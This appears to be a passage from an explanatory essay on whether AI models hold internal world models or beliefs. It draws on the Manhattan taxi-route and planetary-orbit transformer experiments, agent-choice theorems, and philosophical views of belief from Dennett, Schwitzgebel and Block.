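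The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. An agent whose goals referred only to what it observes could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also notes that the best agent in this proof can move at random after its first choice, because the goals have no deadline.

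### Is the recovered model represented inside?

An experimenter could recover an accurate world model from the choices of an agent that does not seem to consult one. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If each either-or goal involves 50 attempts, there are 50 useful values of r for each probability, or 100,000 goals in total. One such agent would look up the best first action for each goal in a table, take it, and then move at random. It would do as well as possible on all of these goals.

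Another agent could instead store the number 0.7 for the wet spot and calculate its choices from it. The two agents make the same choices, so behavior cannot distinguish them, but changing their internal states would. If someone changed 0.7 to 0.4, the second agent would change its answers to many of the either-or goals at once, along with anything else it does that depends on braking. Changing one entry in the first agent's table would alter only one answer. The second agent therefore has a state that represents how well braking works at that spot, while the agent with the table has a list of correct bets from which someone else could work it out. Research on chimpanzees faced the same difficulty with rules that link cues directly to behavior.

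Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A representation also has to be able to be wrong, and the recovered model cannot be badly wrong about common events, because a competent agent has to get those right. To recover a mistaken model, they suggest assuming that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model. The same method would then return that model, but only because they had assumed that the agent has one.

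The table is a less plausible explanation of an agent's behavior when the agent has a wide range of abilities. The table covers only the goals needed for the proof, and Cifuentes notes that the number of goals with n steps grows doubly exponentially in n. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each, so an agent competent at all of them would have to reuse some information across goals. It still might not store that information as one number per transition.

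### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Experiments on trained models show that a system can perform almost perfectly on ordinary cases without a coherent model of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for trips between the endpoints of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The training data included no map. Given a new starting point and destination, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

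Vafa and colleagues tested for a coherent map using the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which defines states much as Moore's equivalence does. Two sequences of turns lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. If the routes reach different intersections, the continuations it accepts should differ wherever the valid ones do.

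Checking only whether the next move is legal is a much weaker test. Suppose players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it stores nothing about the board.

The table compares models trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and on random walks. A perfect map would score 1 on the first two measures. The last two columns show how often the models still produced a valid route when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random valid one.

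| Training routes | Treats same place alike | Distinguishes places | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Even the map for the model trained on random walks included streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional errors would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

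A probe could read the current intersection from the models' activity with 91% to 99% accuracy, so information about location was available on ordinary routes. These experiments do not show whether the models that failed after detours lost track of their location or still had it but could not plan from it.

The model trained on random walks handled frequent detours well, which is a reason not to read too much into the implied maps. Its low score for treating the same place consistently may partly reflect a strict standard. The test counts a continuation as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a small change across that threshold counts as an inconsistency. The detour results don't depend on this threshold, and they are better evidence that the other two models lacked a usable map. All three were small models trained only on directions, so their failures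 are weak evidence of what today's largest models can do.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error). They then trained it on a small sample of true forces to predict the force on each planet. A model that already relied on Newton's laws should be able to learn this from few examples.

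The model's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five sets of solar systems, they found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on one mass and not on distance. They found Newton's law every time when they ran the same search on a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

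In the same study, models trained on the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. They seemed to group together boards that allow the same moves, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

The orbit model may still have learned something general, even though it failed with forces. Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can learn either approach, depending on how many past positions it is given.

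The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with unrelated codes for neighboring bins. It learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues first fixed this problem by using continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The next table shows how accurately probes could read forces and the shape of the ellipse from the new models' activity.

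| Past positions the model can see | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that could see 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, although the other model encoded the forces more precisely. An R² of 0.9 is still high, so each model also carried much of the information that the other encoded more precisely. Like other probe results, these do not show which information the models used.

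A collision that pushes the planet onto a new orbit could provide a behavioral test. A model that works from forces should predict the new orbit correctly once it has seen two positions after the collision. A model that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make errors for longer, because most of those positions belong to the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

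### Is the right pattern of behavior enough?

Some philosophers think we should not decide what a system believes by looking for a particular internal state. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires lets us reliably predict its behavior across many situations. He expected such a system to have a complex internal organization, but his account does not require a separate internal state for each belief. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having enough of the dispositions we associate with that belief, including dispositions to have certain thoughts and feelings as well as to behave outwardly in certain ways.

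On both views, B's extra state does not by itself make Alarms A and B differ in what they believe. Schwitzgebel's view also allows for cases in between. For example, the driving model Alpamayo almost always wrote that it should stop for a vehicle standing across its lane, but hardly changed its planned path. We could say it had some of the dispositions that go with believing the road is blocked and lacked others. On this view, there need be no further fact about whether it really believed the road was blocked.

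Ned Block's 1981 argument is the best-known objection to judging a mind by its behavior alone. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour, written in advance by programmers. It would converse as well as a person but only by looking up replies, and Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. So whether behavior is intelligent must depend on what goes on inside the system. A hazard alarm could work the same way, with a stored response to every possible video. Its responses might be perfect, but it would have no state for "child" that it used in more than one video.

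A common reply is that such a machine could not exist. Even if each frame had only 10 × 10 black or white pixels, there would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, different three-frame videos, far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that passing a conversational test can therefore be good evidence of intelligence, if we assume a reasonable limit on the machine's size.

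This reply works well as a point about evidence, because a real system that handles a very wide range of new scenes cannot have stored a response to each one. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, and anyone who denies that it is intelligent because of how it stores its replies has already conceded that internal organization matters. A defender of the behavioral view could instead accept that the machine would be intelligent, which Block and many others find hard to believe.

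Recent papers on language models disagree about what kind of evidence is missing. *Representation in large language models* argues that internal representations help explain performance that is robust, systematic and flexible, but that benchmarks alone cannot show that a model has them. A model can do well on a benchmark without the underlying ability, or do badly despite having it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn against relying on internal evidence alone. They discuss Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's four conditions for counting internal states as beliefs: the states should generally be accurate, fit together, work across subjects and guide the model's output. Researchers usually look for such states with probes that separate true statements from false ones. But a probe might instead detect whether experts widely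 believe a statement, which would give nearly the same labels. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, although later work found signals that generalize better.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could meet many of these conditions without being a belief. It could be what philosophers call an acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road may act as if a child will follow, without believing that one will. Because acceptance changes with the practical stakes and belief changes with the evidence, Friedman and Duede propose telling them apart by observing a system in many contexts while varying the stakes and the evidence separately.

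Researchers with access to a driving model could combine this proposal with a probe. They could show the model the same blurred shape while raising the penalty for unnecessary braking, and record how often it brakes and what the probe reads. If the model braked less often but the probe's reading stayed the same, the probed state would depend on the evidence and not on the stakes, as a belief should. If the reading changed too, the state would look more like an acceptance.
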